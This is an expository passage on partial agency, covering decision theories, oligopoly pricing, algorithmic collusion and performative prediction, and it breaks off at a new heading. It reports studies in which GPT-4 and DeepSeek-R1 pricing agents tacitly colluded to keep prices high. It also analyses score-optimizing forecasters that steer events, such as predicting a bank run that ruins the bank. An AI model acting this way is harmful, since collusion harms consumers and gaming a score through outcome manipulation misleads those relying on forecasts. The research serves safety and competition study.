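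Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process that can resolve such cases. The agent raises the probability of whichever act currently looks better, revises his beliefs about the world to match, and compares the acts again. Let p be the traveller's probability of staying. A causal traveller values staying at $1,000,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing at $1,000,000 × p − $1,000. Fleeing looks much better at p = 0.9, so p falls, while staying looks much better at p = 0.2, so p rises. The process settles at p = 0.5005, where the two acts are equally good and the traveller has no reason to revise his self-prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Frank Arntzenius with suggesting this solution and James Joyce with a detailed procedure for reaching it.

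They also argue that the result is absurd. At the fixed point, the traveller values each option at $499,500, although he knows that Death will find him. Suppose someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1, and Death can't predict how it will land. Tossing it to choose a city would give him a real 50% chance of survival. But he calculates that the toss is also worth $499,500, so he refuses to pay. A functional traveller accepts that Death's appointment book will match any predictable choice, and saves $1,000 by staying at home.

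Deliberation can also change what an evidential agent does. Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued that it would lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor must be detecting something that influences the choice, and in a rational agent that influence works through beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows her own beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the opaque box is full, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

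Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, examines whether deliberation gets that far. One-boxing looks better to the agent as long as the probability that the box is full is more than 0.001 higher if she one-boxes than if she two-boxes, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is $1,000. Skyrms assumed that this gap closes only as the agent becomes certain what she will do. On that assumption, an agent moving towards one-boxing can get stuck just short of certainty, where the gap is 0.001 and the options tie. Huttegger replies that she has no reason to stop deliberating there, since her choice still carries information about the box. If she keeps learning about herself, the gap shrinks further, two-boxing looks better, and she ends up certain to take both boxes.

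The argument requires the agent to know herself well. If the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection, the gap may remain and she may still one-box. David Lewis objected to Eells that decision theory should also serve people who don't fully know their own minds. Huttegger answers that theories should be compared in their best versions, and that an agent with such hidden influences isn't choosing purely for her own reasons. But a predictor who is right about 99% of people probably knows such things about them, so the two theories would still disagree in many versions of the problem.

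### Is causal decision theory partial?

The claim in *Partial Agency* that causal decision theory is more partial than evidential decision theory holds only for non-causal channels. A causal agent uses every causal channel it knows about. It will skew a forecast to shorten a queue, and if it can visibly commit to going straight in a game of chicken, it will commit and go straight.

Some of the extra channels that evidential agents recognize are also illusory. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who gives up smoking because abstaining is evidence of good health loses a pleasure and gains no protection. In a blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, the same mistake costs money. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no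 termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential owner who receives the letter pays, because paying would mean that the house has no termites. If 1% of houses have termites, whether or not their owners would pay, then owners who would pay lose $10,990 on average and owners who would refuse lose $10,000.

Causal decision theorists say that Newcomb's problem is no different. The predictor has gone and the box is sealed, so the choice cannot affect whether the million is there, even though the two are correlated. Kment presents a supporting argument that goes back to Nozick. If you could see inside the opaque box, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, so you should do now what you know you would do with better information. One-boxers do leave richer, but on this view that is because the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Before the prediction is made,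 a causal agent can still influence it, so it would gladly sign a contract to take one box, or even pay to change its decision theory.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed's examples make this reply harder to defend. In one that Kment discusses, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You must bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and those laws guaranteed that you would not raise your arm now. Raising your arm pays $10 if the proposition is true and costs $1 if it is false. Keeping it down pays $1 if the proposition is true and costs $10 if it is false. You can't influence yesterday or the laws, so a standard causal agent gives the proposition the same probability whether or not it raises its arm, and finds raising it better by $9. But the proposition is false if the arm goes up, so that agent is certain to lose $1, while anyone who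 keeps their arm down wins $1.

Kment concludes that the causal agent has imagined an impossible combination of an act, a past and a set of laws. In place of the standard theory, Kment proposes that people should reason evidentially to the extent that they think facts beyond their influence determine their act, and causally otherwise.

Functional decision theorists object to the claim that only an action's causal effects matter in choosing it. Suppose two people who reason identically must choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a causal agent compares the two moves while assuming a fixed probability that the other player cooperates. Nash players make the same assumption. Defecting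 then looks $1,000 better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get $1,000 each. A functional agent cooperates because it reasons that its twin will reach the same conclusion it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the charge that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million dollars, regardless of how they reach that decision.

MacDermott and colleagues separate two ideas in functional decision theory. When both boxes are transparent and a functional agent can see the million, it still leaves the $1,000 behind because it is updateless, like the agent who hands over £1 in the coin bet. An updateless causal agent would do the same. Updatelessness is not enough for the twins, because changing one twin's policy does not physically change the other's. A functional agent also has to treat both policies as logical consequences of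 the same reasoning.

Nobody has a general method for working out such logical dependence. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that functional decision theory has no comparable method, and call this perhaps its largest open problem. In simple stories about twins and predictors, the author specifies what depends on what. When a rival reasons only somewhat as you do, it is unclear how much of the rival's behaviour you should let vary.

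Sjölander offers a measure that avoids logical dependence. Suppose a policy-maker could teach a whole population to follow either causal or evidential decision theory. The causal population would take both boxes, and the evidential one would take one. The evidential population would earn more if switching from causal to evidential theory lowered the chance of a "two boxes" prediction by more than $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points. A predictor who watches people's eye movements or brain activity might easily respond that strongly. If the predictor relied only on age, sex and education, the switch would not affect the predictions, and the causal population would earn $1,000 more per person.

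Whether causal decision theory is partial therefore depends on whether we take the agent to be choosing an act or a way of making decisions. Once the box is sealed, an agent who compares acts overlooks none of their effects, but it does leave out any effect its way of making decisions may have had on the prediction.

Neal defends two-boxing when the predictor is realistic and works from statistical patterns, such as how philosophy students tend to choose. A nearly perfect predictor, Neal argues, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and participants could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. The simulated participant's choice causes the box to be filled or left empty. A causal agent who cares about the original's winnings and sees even a 1% chance of being the simulation would therefore take one box, because the expected gain is $10,000 and the expected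 cost is $990.

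## Price-takers and price-setters

A price-taker treats the market price as fixed when deciding how much to trade, like the shopkeeper who stocks eggs at the going price. In economists' standard model of a competitive market, firms are price-takers. A price-setter accounts for its own effect on the price.

Suppose flour mills supply a town, and each tonne of flour costs $10 to make. If the mills sell Q tonnes in total, the price is 100 − Q dollars a tonne. A price-taking mill would make more whenever the price is above $10 and nothing when it is below $10, so the market settles only at $10. The mills then sell 90 tonnes and earn no profit.

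A mill with no rivals does better by selling 45 tonnes at $55 each. To sell a 46th tonne, it would have to lower the price of every tonne to $54. It would gain $54 on the new tonne but lose $1 on each of the other 45, so its revenue would rise by only $9, less than the $10 the tonne costs to make. Marginal revenue, the rate at which revenue rises with output, is 100 − 2Q here, which is Q less than the price. A price-taker ignores this gap, just as the council that took the fuel queue as given ignored the drivers' response. The monopolist accounts for it, increases sales until 100 − 2Q = 10, and makes a profit of $2,025.

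In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot analysed the cases in between. A Cournot firm knows that its own output affects the price but treats its rivals' output as fixed. If one of two mills makes 30 tonnes and the other makes q tonnes, the price is 70 − q dollars, and the second mill does best by also making 30. The price is then $40, and neither mill can gain by changing its output alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. With n mills, each sells 90/(n + 1) tonnes and the price is 10 + 90/(n + 1) dollars.

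| Mills | Output of each (tonnes) | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | $55 | $2,025 |
| 2 | 30 | $40 | $900 |
| 9 | 9 | $19 | $81 |
| 99 | 0.9 | $10.90 | $0.81 |
| Price-takers | 90 in total | $10 | $0 |

A Cournot firm is still a partial agent if its rivals can react, because it treats their output as fixed. Suppose one of two mills is instead a Stackelberg leader, and the other's best reply to an output of q tonnes is (90 − q)/2. The leader makes 45 tonnes, its rival cuts back to 22.5, and the price is $32.50. The leader earns $1,012.50, compared with $900 if it had treated its rival's output as fixed.

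### When ignoring one's influence is rational

A mill that ignores its own effect on the price loses less profit by doing so when there are more mills. Starting from any row of the table, such a mill would expand until the price fell to $10, assuming its rivals' output stayed the same. A monopolist would lose $2,025 this way, while one of 99 mills would lose 81 cents.

Those 81 cents are the small mill's entire profit, but only because its costs never rise. Suppose instead that each of the 99 mills has a marginal cost that starts at $10 a tonne and rises by $99 for every tonne it makes. Price-taking mills then sell 45 tonnes in total at $55 a tonne and make a profit of about $10.23 each. A mill that held back some flour to raise the price would gain about a tenth of a cent, which is less than the cost of working out how much to hold back.

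Robert Aumann's *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964) studies the limiting case, in which no single trader has any effect on the price. It represents traders as points on a line, each with no length. Price-taking in such a market isn't partial agency, because traders have no influence on the price to ignore. Aumann proved that the competitive outcomes in this market are exactly those that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves.

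Real markets have finitely many traders, so a trader may be able to gain by misrepresenting what they want, for instance by pretending to be less eager to sell. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (1976), by John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite, shows that this gain shrinks towards zero as the market grows, provided that small changes in the market cause only small changes in the equilibrium price. Without that condition, even a tiny trader may be able to move the market from one price to a very different one.

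Price-takers' incentive to be honest also depends on the market's rules. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call rules "strategy-proof in the large" if, in a big market, reporting honestly is close to optimal for someone who faces a realistic spread of reports from others. Suppose many identical items are selling at a market-clearing price of $60, and a bidder who values one at $100 has no influence over that price. If all winners pay $60, the bidder loses nothing by bidding $100. If winners pay their own bids, the bidder should bid just over $60, however many others there are.

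Being small limits only what a trader can gain by acting alone. If all 99 mills in the first market restricted output together, they could share the monopolist's profit and earn $20.45 each instead of $0.81.

### Small traders in prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders earn money by forecasting an event, and the public reads the market's combined forecast. If that forecast can influence the event, a trader has a reason to distort the forecast, as a lone forecaster does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the distortion is small when every trader is small.

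In their model, each trader submits one probability, and the market's forecast is the average of these, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. The event's true probability depends on that average, and a proper scoring rule determines each trader's reward. At an equilibrium, the gap between a trader's report and the true probability is at most proportional to the trader's weight multiplied by the event's sensitivity to the market forecast. Under the squared penalty, the gap for a report strictly between 0 and 1 is exactly

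report − true probability = weight × sensitivity × (report − ½).

For example, suppose a market forecasts whether a concert will sell out, and favourable forecasts attract buyers. The true probability is 0.36 + 0.4 × the market forecast, so a forecast of 60% would be accurate. Traders with equal weights reach these equilibria:

| Traders | Market forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 68.0% |
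| 2 | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| 100 | 60.07% | 60.03% |

A lone trader exaggerates because that makes the concert easier to predict. A trader who is one of a hundred has almost no effect on the concert, so they do best by being accurate.

One large trader can make the market's forecast less accurate. If a single trader holds half the capital and many tiny traders hold the rest, the large trader reports 63.6%, the market forecasts 62.3%, and the true probability is 60.9%. Each tiny trader reports the true probability and so is more accurate than the market. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the public might therefore prefer to read the small traders' forecasts, but the event would then respond to those forecasts instead.

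Traders who combine have the same effect. If all hundred agreed to maximize their joint score, they would act as one trader and announce 80%, just as two mills would raise the price from $40 to $55 if they merged. The theorem therefore requires traders to be independent as well as small. It also assumes that everyone forecasts once and knows how the event responds. Oesterheld and colleagues do not prove that an equilibrium always exists, and they leave open what happens when traders forecast repeatedly.

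### Who changes the price?

If every firm takes the price as given, it is unclear how the price ever changes. Kenneth Arrow took up this problem in *Toward a theory of price adjustment* (1959). Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *Foundations of price dynamics*, describe it as a logical gap in the theory of perfect competition, which explains how firms choose quantities but leaves no place for a rational decision about prices. The solution proposed there implies that perfect competition can hold only at equilibrium.

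At a price of $8, buyers in the flour market want 92 tonnes and no mill will make any. A mill could offer flour at $12 and find plenty of customers, but it would then be choosing a price. To choose well, it has to know how sales would respond to its price, so it needs to be a price-setter at least until the market settles.

Many sellers now let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that over a third of vendors had automated their pricing in a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon. The paper's own experiments examined whether such software might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between firms.

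The two mills show how that could happen. If each sold 22.5 tonnes, the price would be $55 and each would earn $1,012.50 a week. Either could raise its output to 33.75 tonnes and gain about $127 that week. But if the other mill then returned to Cournot output for good, the cheat would earn $112.50 less in every later week. A myopic mill would always cheat, but one that values next week's dollar at more than about 53 cents would not. Economists use the term "tacit collusion" for cooperation that rests on the threat of retaliation.

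Calvano and colleagues used a simple form of Q-learning, in which a program keeps its value estimates in a table and updates one entry at a time. Two programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices, and each could see both firms' previous prices. They ended up earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn compared with competing firms. When one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

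Like the naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each program did not account for its rival's learning. But it could still learn that a price cut today led to low prices tomorrow, an effect the Cournot firm leaves out. When the programs weighted the next period's profit at only 35% of the present period's, their share of the extra profit fell to 16%. Up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could have come from the coarse list of available prices.

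### High prices from incomplete learning

Myopic programs can also end up with high prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated two sellers with no memory of past prices and no interest in future profit, which rules out any threat of retaliation. The cheaper seller won the whole market, equal prices split it, each unit cost $2, and no one would pay more than $10. Only the learning rule differed between the simulations:

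| What a program updates | Final prices in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Only the price it has just charged | 5.06 to 10, median 8.34 |
| Every price, given the rival's current price | 2.13 in every run |
| The price charged, plus others where the fact that higher prices reduce sales shows the estimate to be wrong | 2.03 to 3.84, median 2.13 |

Under the first rule, a program's profit estimates for prices it isn't charging can be badly out of date. Suppose both programs charge $8 and earn $3 each. Charging slightly less would win the whole market and earn almost $6. But the program may have last tried that lower price when its rival was cheaper still, and earned nothing. If every other estimate is below $3, both programs stay at $8. Under the second rule, each program's estimates immediately favor undercutting its rival, and within about 105 rounds prices fall to the competitive level, which is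 2.03 or 2.13 depending on which of two equilibria the sellers reach.

Both kinds of program are partial agents. The first kind keeps its old estimates fixed while the rival's price changes, which can prevent competition. The second kind treats the rival's price as fixed, as a Nash player does, which produces competition. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) gives a theoretical account of both results.

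*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that, in a class of price-competition games, Nash equilibrium is the only lasting outcome when Q-learning programs update their value estimates for every price in this way. It also cites a contrary result, in which updating every option weakened competition in an auction with three unequal bidders. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) studies programs that update only the estimate for the price they charged. It derives conditions under which high prices persist for any number of firms, and a lower bound on the probability that high prices emerge.

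The timing of price changes also matters. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds hardly any collusion between memoryless programs that change their prices at different times. A program that raises its price alone loses its customers to a rival that is still cheap, so it doesn't learn that high prices can be profitable.

A seller can also ignore its rivals' prices when it estimates demand. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call such a seller "oblivious" and one that includes those prices "informed". In one of their examples, a seller's average demand is 2.5 − p + 0.4r, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximizes joint revenue is 2.08.

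If the two prices have always risen and fallen together, an oblivious seller estimates demand as 2.5 − 0.6p. Customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, because the rival raised its price whenever the seller did. The seller's best price on this estimate is 2.08, the same as the collusive price. If the two prices vary independently, the seller estimates the effect of its own price correctly, and prices settle at 1.56.

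Wu and Zeevi show that markets of oblivious sellers reach competitive prices if the sellers keep experimenting with random price changes. If they experiment too little, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels. In a mixed market, informed sellers always earn more than oblivious ones. If sellers can choose which type to be, the only equilibrium is for all of them to be informed, and prices are then competitive.

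Calvano and colleagues object to treating every high price as collusion. They argue that firms would quickly drop software that misses profitable price cuts, so high prices that result from poor learning may not last. Prices supported by retaliation are harder to undercut, because the software is already close to its best response. In a typical setting, their programs lost only about 0.2% by not responding optimally to each other. But the programs learned slowly, needing 850,000 periods on average in one typical case.

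### Language models as price-setters

Large language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximize long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales. The agents' prices settled above the competitive level. Instructions that stressed profitability led to near-monopoly profits, while instructions that mentioned winning sales by charging less led to lower prices. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

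Some of the plans the agents wrote for their next move warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings mattered, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with such a warning, and let the agent choose again. Its prices rose substantially. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original increase came from this concern.

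Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead each seller was to maximize profit:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
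| Five patient | 3% |

Here myopia did produce competitive prices, unlike in the simulations by Asker and colleagues, probably because a language model can work out without trying it that a lower price would win customers. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, as real ones usually do. But differences did not always weaken it. When a large model faced a smaller one, the smaller followed the larger's lead, and prices were still 21% above the competitive level.

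Language models may also collude by dividing up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms with lasting memory came to specialize in different goods without communicating directly.

Evidence from real markets is sparser. Keppo and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors adopted it. Fish and colleagues cite another in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so it is hard to tell whether high prices come from programs that anticipate retaliation or ones that have never learned what a price cut would earn.

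## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people act on any forecast with enough authority, and their actions change the outcome it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the three economists showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously, without jumps.

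The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Let p be the forecast and R(p) the outcome it leads to, both between 0 and 1. Then R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R has no jumps, the difference is zero for some p, and that forecast is correct. Simon had election forecasts in mind, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. The theorem does not show how to find the correct forecast, or whether anyone would want to publish it.

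### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences its own target. In their framework, putting a model with parameters θ into use produces data with a distribution D(θ). The performative risk of the model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

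PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters θ appear twice in PR(θ), once in the loss and once in the data distribution. A performatively optimal model minimizes PR(θ) while accounting for both, and corresponds to a Stackelberg leader's strategy. A performatively stable model minimizes average loss on the data it produces, with the distribution of those data held fixed, so retraining it on those data gives the same model.

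Suppose a newspaper announces a probability p that a town's shops will run out of candles before a storm. Worried readers buy candles early, so the true probability is q = 0.1 + 0.5p. The squared-error loss is (1 − p)² if the candles run out and p² if they do not, so the expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Substituting for q reduces this to 0.1 + 0.3p.

The only fixed point is p = 0.2, where the expected loss is 0.16. A forecaster that also optimizes its influence announces 0, although it believes the probability is then 0.1. Its expected loss is 0.10. The table shows what happens if the newspaper starts at 0.8 and repeatedly announces the frequency its last forecast produced.

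| Announcement | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.205 |
| 0.275 | 0.2375 | 0.1825 |
| 0.2 (stable) | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0 (optimal) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Retraining lowers the loss in every round here, but only because the newspaper's first announcement was above 0.2. A newspaper that starts at the optimum and retrains will announce 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, and its loss will rise from 0.10 towards 0.16.

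Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide any change in performative risk into learning, which improves the fit to present conditions, and steering, which changes the conditions. Moving the forecast from 0.2 to 0 worsens the fit, and would raise the loss from 0.16 to 0.20 if the true probability stayed at 0.2. But announcing 0 also lowers the true probability to 0.1, and this steering reduces the loss from 0.20 to 0.10.

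### Why stable forecasts are honest

Let f(p) be the true probability after the forecast p is public. A forecast p* is stable if no other report would have a higher expected score with the true probability held fixed at f(p*). With a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f, where f(p*) = p*. Treutlein and Hudson give a short proof.

If p* is a fixed point, then f(p*) = p*. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting p* is optimal when the probability is p*, so p* is stable. Conversely, if p* is stable, then reporting p* is optimal when the probability is f(p*). Under a strictly proper rule, only f(p*) is optimal in that case, so p* = f(p*).

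The proof applies to a forecaster who can report any probability. A model with few parameters may be unable to match the true probability in every case. For such a model, stability means only that no other model of the same kind would fit the resulting data better.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining always reaches a stable model. It depends on three numbers:

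- ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- β is the most that the gradient of the loss can change for each unit of shift in the data.
- γ is the least that the gradient changes for each unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards everywhere, so γ is above zero.

If the model in use changes by d, the data shift by at most εd and the gradient changes by at most εβd. Bringing the gradient back to zero then changes the retrained model by at most εβd/γ. So if ρ = εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most ρ. In the candle example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is ½, so ρ is ½. The distance from 0.2 halves each round, from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15.

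Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, who then adjust their finances to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted a little, but diverged when they adjusted a lot. However, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that if outcomes also depend partly on something the model does not affect, suitably rescaled or regularized retraining can pick out that part, even when the model's own influence is stronger.

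If the influence is weak, a stable model is also nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a loss with bounded slope, the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε. With stronger influence there is no such comfort. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a perfectly calibrated forecast can have the highest performative risk of all. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.)

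A change to the candle example shows how this can happen. If the true probability is 0.1 + 0.8p, the only fixed point is ½, where the expected loss is 0.25. Announcing 0 or 1 gives a loss of 0.10, and every other forecast has a loss between these values. Retraining still converges because ρ is 0.8, but from any other starting point the loss rises in every round as the forecast approaches ½, the worst forecast available. A forecast of ½ matches the resulting probability but gives readers the least possible information.

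### Two ways to take the gradient

The solution a learning algorithm reaches depends on whether it takes the gradient before or after averaging over outcomes. Ordinary training samples outcomes, takes the gradient of the loss for each one, and averages those gradients. Each gradient treats its outcome as fixed, so the average leaves out the forecast's effect on which outcomes occur. In the original candle example, the average gradient is 2(p − q), or p − 0.2, which is zero at the stable forecast.

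Differentiating the average itself adds a second term, which is the rate at which the forecast changes the probability multiplied by the difference between the two possible losses:

0.5 × [(1 − p)² − p²] = 0.5 − p.

The two terms add up to 0.3 for every p, so the loss always falls as p falls, and gradient descent takes p to 0. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction*, state the general rule that the gradient through the model is zero at a stable model, while at an optimal model it cancels out the gradient through the data. In one of their examples, retraining by gradient steps passed the optimum and continued to a stable point with higher risk.

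When a forecast affects its own outcome, the ordinary gradient omits that effect, just as if a programmer had inserted a stop-gradient by hand. This happens because the learning algorithm receives the outcome as a plain number, with no record of how the forecast affected it.

Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, do capture the effect of a forecast on the outcome. They try different actions and make the ones with better results more likely. A newspaper that sometimes announced 0.1 and sometimes 0.3 would record average losses of 0.13 and 0.19. It would shift towards the lower forecast without knowing why it did better. Treutlein and Hudson note that an algorithm that learns the average score of each possible forecast, then picks the forecast with the highest score, would also find the optimum.

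The difference can be large when the loss measures something other than accuracy. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* considers a seller whose sales fall as prices rise. Suppose weekly sales are 80 − 5 × price. Revenue is then highest at a price of $8, at $320 a week. A seller who treats last week's sales as fixed will conclude that a higher price would earn more, and will keep raising the price in small steps toward $16, the only stable price, at which sales are zero.

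In a version with 100 products, retraining converged to the stable prices, while gradient descent with an explicit model of how customers respond reached the optimal ones. A policy-gradient method did less well, probably because its estimates were too noisy.

Retraining needs only fresh data, but finding the optimum requires some knowledge of how people respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) therefore classifies problems in the field by how much is known about the distribution map. *Performative Prediction made practical* argues that this knowledge is hard to get, because many other things change the data at the same time and it would be unethical to try different models on different groups of people just to see how they react. For this reason, engineers often prefer plain retraining, which makes them partial optimizers by necessity.

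### How inaccurate the best-scoring report can be

In 1956, McCarthy explicitly assumed that forecasters have no influence on the event they predict, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Oesterheld and colleagues calculate how much can go wrong without that assumption.

Under squared error, the two gradient terms are 2(p − q) and s(1 − 2p), where s is the slope of the response. They cancel at a best report strictly between 0 and 1, so p − q = s(p − ½) and the error is at most s/2. The same bound holds if the best report is 0 or 1. If s is below 1, the report is also within s/(2(1 − s)) of the fixed point.

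These limits allow serious errors. If a forecast of p makes the true probability 0.24 + 0.5p, the best-scoring forecast is 0%, but the event then happens 24% of the time. The honest forecast would have been 48%. In simulations with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the limits were tight for slopes up to ½. At steeper slopes the largest errors shrank, because the event follows the forecast more closely. They also generated random responses for events with five outcomes. In the 948 cases that finished running, the average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, much smaller than the general limits allow.

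A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. For any limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper rule keeps the best report as close to the truth as one likes. But the stakes must then vary enormously. The same small error might cost an expert a few cents near a probability of ½ and millions of dollars near ⅔. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar problem, and that no proper rule can give the guarantee with three or more outcomes. In a more specific model with two outcomes and audits, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

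The alternative is to keep the scoring rule and change what the forecaster optimizes. One way uses regret, the difference between a forecaster's total score and the score of the best alternative. Treutlein and Hudson evaluate the alternatives using the probabilities that the forecaster's own announcements produced. In the original candle example, a newspaper that always announces 0.2 has no regret, because 0.2 is the best report for an event with a probability of 0.2. If it always announces 0, it loses 0.10 per round on average, while a rival reporting 0.1 for the same events would have lost 0.09.

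Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under some technical conditions, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if average prediction error does. Other researchers define regret using the outcomes each alternative forecast would have produced. This reverses the results, so that announcing 0 has no regret and announcing 0.2 has a regret of 0.06 per round.

### When there is no fixed point

The 1954 theorem fails if the outcome jumps as the prediction changes, which often happens in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The help makes these students more likely to graduate, so the true chance jumps at the cutoff.

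In the extreme case, an event always happens if its announced probability is ½ or less and never happens otherwise. No forecast is correct, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the forecaster randomize. They count a mixture of models as stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that a learning algorithm produces such a mixture, however people respond, if its average regret shrinks to zero when calculated with past outcomes held fixed. The mixture gives equal weight to each model the algorithm has used so far.

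For example, the forecaster could announce 49% half the time and 51% the other half. The event then happens half the time, and the average loss is 0.2601, compared with 0.25 for the best single forecast for those data, 50%. The mixture is therefore nearly stable, and bringing the two numbers closer together shrinks the difference in loss. But the event happens exactly when the forecaster announces 49%, so a reader who knew this could predict it perfectly, even though the two forecasts are almost the same and about right on average.

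Randomizing also helps when a stable model exists but is hard to find, because a stable mixture is still easy to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm.

Finding the mixture may still require deploying many models, which is difficult for a company that collects data daily but changes its model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) exponentially reduces the number of models needed for a given precision. It also shows that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in its mixture gives a single stable model.

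### When there are several fixed points

Continuity guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be more. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that forecasts a run on a bank. Depositors who read that a run is likely withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces p, the true probability is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once they are public.

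| Announcement | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A newspaper that optimizes its score through every channel will announce that a run is certain. This forecast has the lowest expected loss, and it almost certainly ruins the bank. A newspaper that retrains will settle at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. It has no preference between the two, but the bank survives if the first guess is 55% and probably fails if it is 65%.

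Partial optimization therefore removes the forecaster's incentive to pick a particular fixed point. Which one it reaches may instead depend on the starting point, the order of the data or the size of the training steps. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than choosing a fixed point to maximize a score, since nothing pushes systematically towards a particular outcome. An arbitrary fixed point can still be disastrous, though. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest use of such a forecaster is to ask only about things it cannot influence. Failing that, they suggest questions with a single fixed point that is known to be safe.

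### Answering with a set

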